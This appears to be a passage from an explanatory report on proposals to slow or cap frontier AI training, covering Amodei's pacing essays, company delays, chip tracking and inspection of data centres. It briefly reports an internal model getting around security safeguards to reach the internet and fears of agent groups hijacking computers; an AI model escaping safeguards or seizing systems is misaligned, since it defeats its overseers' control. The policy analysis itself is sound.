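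The requirement to maintain a working shutdown ability may therefore be more valuable than the secretary's power to order a shutdown. But the bill doesn't explicitly require companies to test that ability, and audits come only after an order. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises. Without them, a company could discover during an emergency that its shutdown mechanism doesn't work.

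## International limits on training and how to verify them

No government can shut down an AI system that has already spread across many countries, so some researchers and company leaders want countries to agree on limits before anyone trains one. A limit in a single country may achieve little. If American developers were nine months ahead of Chinese ones and stopped for a year while China continued at the same speed, Chinese developers would finish the year three months past the point where the Americans stopped. The dangerous model would then be built in China instead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticizes the idea of an AI race with China but accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

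The example probably exaggerates China's speed, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have no new ones to copy during a pause. A pause shorter than the lead would use up only part of it. But a limit meant to last for years would need other countries to join.

### A halt, a cap or a slower pace

The most restrictive proposal is a halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what governments would need to stop AI capabilities from advancing anywhere. Limiting the main training run might not be enough, because if a dangerous model already existed, governments would also have to restrict inference and post-training, which adds abilities to a model after its main training run.

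A cap would ban training runs above a fixed size. No compute threshold in current law does this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four plans with caps. One sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be illegal under the two stricter plans and would need a license under the others.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose the strictest cap. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training above 10²² FLOP. Leading developers already train far above the cap, so it would effectively halt new frontier models, although people could keep using current applications that are safe.

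Under a slower pace, developers could keep building stronger models but would have to wait for safety work to catch up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the most prominent advocate of this approach.

| | Halt | Cap on training compute | Slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers may still do | Run existing models that are safe | Train any model below the cap | Train stronger models after waiting and testing |
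| What another country must check | Chips, training, research and possibly inference | The size of every large training run | When a company uses its newest model, and for what |
| How it can fail | A secret project continues | Better methods produce a dangerous model below the cap | The waiting time is too short or developers waste it |

The slower pace would burden developers least, but a foreign government would find it especially hard to verify. Satellite images can reveal a large data center but not whether the researchers inside are following a waiting period.

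### What a halt would need

Barnett and colleagues rate how ready the technology is for each part of a halt. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means that no working prototype exists.

| Level of restriction | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Shipment records, inspections, continuous monitoring of data centers | Moving chips into a few declared data centers | Location checks built into chips |
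| Limiting what chips do | Compute thresholds, controls at the data center | Capability thresholds, chips suited only to inference | Limits built into chips, monitoring software, control of consumer chips |
| Limiting the spread of models | Restricting users and open releases | Protecting weights and training methods | Models that nobody can retrain or run on other hardware |
| Limiting research | Tracking key researchers | Banning dangerous lines of research, monitoring researchers' computers | None listed |
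| Stopping chip production | Spotting new factories, shutting down existing ones | Controlling equipment and materials, inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |

These grades measure technical feasibility, not political feasibility. For example, governments could track the movements of leading AI researchers with existing technology, but many people would strongly object. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that waiting until dangerous systems exist would require even more intrusive measures and might be too late.

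Stopping chip production is drastic but relatively easy to verify. Rival governments could use satellite images and electricity data to see whether a factory was running, without having to know how existing chips were being used. Barnett and colleagues think that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades if it came early enough. That seems optimistic, because they expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold within two years of their 2025 paper, and developers would keep learning to do more with the chips they already had. They also suggest banning some research on better training methods, but that ban would be much harder to verify than a factory closure.

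### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, he said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones involved, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers.

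He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
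2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

On November 30, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for US legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Companies could not proceed with models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. The rules would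 cover only companies at or near the frontier.

The speed limit is the most unusual part. The proposed rule, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), would bar a significantly more capable model from helping to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He doesn't want to ban the routine work developers already use AI for, such as writing code to filter data.

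If a company trained two such models a year, a 90-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research for about half the year. Staff could continue the research with the previous model, so the rule would slow the feedback between generations of models without stopping it. It would also give testers time to find problems before a flawed model helped build the next one.

### The link to chip controls on China

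Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its chip export controls. The two are connected because a country with a larger lead can wait longer without falling behind. Anthropic argues in an essay about AI leadership in 2028 that export controls protect the democracies' lead in compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

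This makes an American slowdown easier to defend but may make an agreement harder to reach. To China, an offer to slow down together while the chip controls remain could look like a request to stay behind. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes a hostile reaction to the September essay's proposals on China. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but that would reduce the lead that allows it to wait.

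Bauschard's more basic objection is that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in models may not bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. If so, the United States could accept a smaller lead in exchange for an agreement and would have less reason to insist on every chip control.

Amodei's position on a complete pause depends on verification. In November he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

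### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and has begun working with them. It has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

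For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though the model can still help with safety and security work. The company has paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and is now moving more than 100 others. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

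ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead. But METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' skill at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with six weeks lost would still produce about 1.8 times the progress of a full year at the earlier pace.

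Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too short. If six more generations of models remained before people lost control, six waits would add only 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do. Amodei believes that careful developers can make AI safe and that stopping would leave authoritarian states to build it first. They therefore disagree about whether the companies that carried on would be more dangerous than Anthropic, and whether one company stopping would persuade others to follow. There is little evidence on either question.

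### How OpenAI and others replied

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours of the September essay and promised embedded evaluators too, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay came after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

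OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei would instead limit how quickly AI gets ahead of people. A limit on relative capability addresses worries about loss of control more directly, but it is hard to write into a treaty because a model can be far better than people at mathematics and worse at reading a diagram.

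Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei. Scientific American had earlier quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa as saying there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Musk would never accept one. Musk's endorsement weakens that prediction only slightly, since agreeing on social media is much easier than delaying a model. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued against slowing down, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice to "run as fast as you can."

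According to Parekh, Washington initially called the pacing idea a hoax. But the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on September 29, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. These commitments are voluntary and apply to American companies, so they do little to reassure China or other countries about what those companies are training.

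### Finding the chips and checking their use

A treaty would normally begin with each country declaring its AI chips and their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the remaining work into three problems: bringing new chips into monitored sites, finding existing chips that nobody declared, and making sure declared chips aren't used to break the rules.

They think governments could now solve the problem of new chips. The supply chain is so concentrated that inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data center. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. The cost would be high, but a secret factory for frontier chips is not currently feasible.

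Koopmanschap and Barten describe monitoring declared chips with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeated samples of the declared training. Controls inside the chips could reduce the need for people on site. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. A large data center is relatively easy to shut down because all its chips are in one place.

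Undeclared chips are the hardest to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total. Epoch was cataloging large sites rather than searching for hidden ones, so a government could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, even after further tracing, perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

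Satellites can usually spot a data center that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, by its cooling equipment. In a test, one classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites use cooling like that of a supermarket or hospital, and 100 H100s can fit in a 12-meter container.

The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to exceed three of the proposed caps if their chips ran at 40% of full speed.

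| Hidden H100s | How visible the site is | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Looks like a container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Usually detectable unless someone conceals it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
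| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is fairly easy to verify, because a developer would need an enormous site to exceed it within a year. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to find sites too small for satellites to detect. As better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, governments will have to lower the cap and search for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first measure to reach that point.

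The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure applies only to sites that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government trying hard could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

### Inspecting a declared data center

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and a country declares a data center with 20,000 H100s. The operator reports that over the past 30 days, half the chips trained a model using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other half answered customers' requests. Inspectors could check this in four steps:

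1. They compare the serial numbers of 300 randomly chosen chips with the declaration. If the operator has secretly replaced 1% of the chips with dummies, the inspectors have a 95% chance of picking at least one. If it has replaced only 0.1%, their chance is 26%.
2. They measure the site's electricity use. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, it should be about 20 megawatts. A reading of 22 megawatts could mean that another 2,000 chips are running somewhere in the building.
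3. They check whether the reported training fits the time available. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 23 days, which leaves nearly a week to explain.
4. They repeat part of the training, using weights that the operator saved after each of its 1,000 segments. The inspectors choose 30 segments at random. If the operator invented a tenth of the segments, they have a 96% chance of choosing at least one of those. Repeating all 30 would take 1,000 trusted chips about a week.

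If the operator had continued the training run during the unexplained week, the total would have reached about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the cap. The inspectors would need power and network records to show that the chips had been idle or doing something else.

The chips serving customers are a bigger problem. In 30 days those 10,000 chips could also have performed about 10²⁵ operations. Training on all of them would produce different network traffic from serving customers. But if the operator diverted only 1,000 chips, the difference would be smaller, and the secret run would reach the cap in about ten months. Permanent monitoring would therefore be much more useful than an annual visit.

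Even if the inspectors did all this perfectly, they could miss a violation in another building. They could also approve a dangerous model trained legally below the cap, perhaps with a new method or on another model's answers. Repeating the training could also expose the weights, and an American company is unlikely to show them to Chinese inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other.

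They also leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation. The treaty could cut off the violator's chip supply, but that would be a weak threat to a government that had already trained the model it wanted. Barnett and colleagues describe another plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. This would need no court or treaty body, but a state that misjudged a rival's project could start a serious conflict.

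### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed to limit training. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei's November essay links to a White House fact sheet on these steps, so at least the American side has put them in writing. The reporting channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an AI incident for an attack, but it doesn't give either of them access to the other's data centers.

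The accounts of their November meeting in Shenzhen are less firm. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that President Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said they should keep AI "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

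These statements suggest that both governments see some common danger. None sets a training limit, requires either government to declare chips, or allows inspections. A government could also promise to keep AI under human control and still train much larger models, since each government can decide for itself whether its systems are under control.

The Toda Peace Institute argues that an agreement among democracies would not be enough, and proposes that the UN General Assembly begin work on verification before the next major advance. This would give a say to countries that face the risks but don't build frontier models. But the first agreement could involve fewer governments, because the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips control most of what inspectors would need to see.

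### Secret projects and lost benefits

The strongest objection to a long halt is that someone could cheat. A secret project would gain a larger advantage the longer everyone else stopped. The chips already smuggled into China make the problem worse, because a treaty would require China to declare them and their owners have good reason to deny having them. The United States might have to offer an amnesty to get an honest declaration.

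Imperfect verification can still be worthwhile, because a secret developer would have to work with fewer chips and staff, and one employee could reveal the project. A treaty that forced cheaters to use 10,000 hidden chips instead of a million visible ones would slow them considerably. This is a better argument for delaying dangerous models than for preventing them permanently.

Slowing down also means giving up benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. The loss would be smaller if a treaty halted only training, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. Delaying a medical advance by a year is terrible for the people who need it, but later patients still benefit, whereas a catastrophic loss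 of control could be permanent. That favors accepting some delay if the danger is real and the time is used to reduce it, but it doesn't justify a halt with no conditions for lifting it.

### Companies setting their own limits

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because governments require them. An evaluator who relies on a company for access, and perhaps hopes to work there, may hesitate to criticize it. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's failed oversight of Enron.

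In his second essay, Amodei partly addresses this by asking for legal requirements and government testing. His proposal would be better if a public agency chose and paid the evaluators and companies couldn't dismiss them. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic can change or end its own arrangements.

Companies that cooperate voluntarily also face a legal risk. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then get less choice and pay more. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the subscribers' claim that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement.

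Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the relevant question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Both Amodei and Altman have a point. Anthropic can delay its own model without an agreement, and companies can publish safety research without discussing release dates. But a joint promise to wait 90 days before using new models would limit competition directly, so it needs clearer legal protection. A law that imposed the same wait on everyone would largely avoid this legal problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

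A legal limit could still entrench the leaders. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead when he made them. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, so investors evidently did not expect the policy to ruin the company, though other news may have contributed to the rise. Whether a limit protects the leader depends on its design. A halt would preserve the leader's advantage for as long as it lasted, while a cap would let others catch up in model size. A waiting period would mostly slow the leader if it applied only to models that advanced the frontier.

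The same problem arises between countries. China would have little reason to accept a halt that left American companies permanently ahead, and the United States would resist a cap that let Chinese companies catch up. Both could more easily accept a cap well above any model their companies had trained so far. Inspectors could also verify such a cap more easily, but it would not restrain developers until they came close to it.
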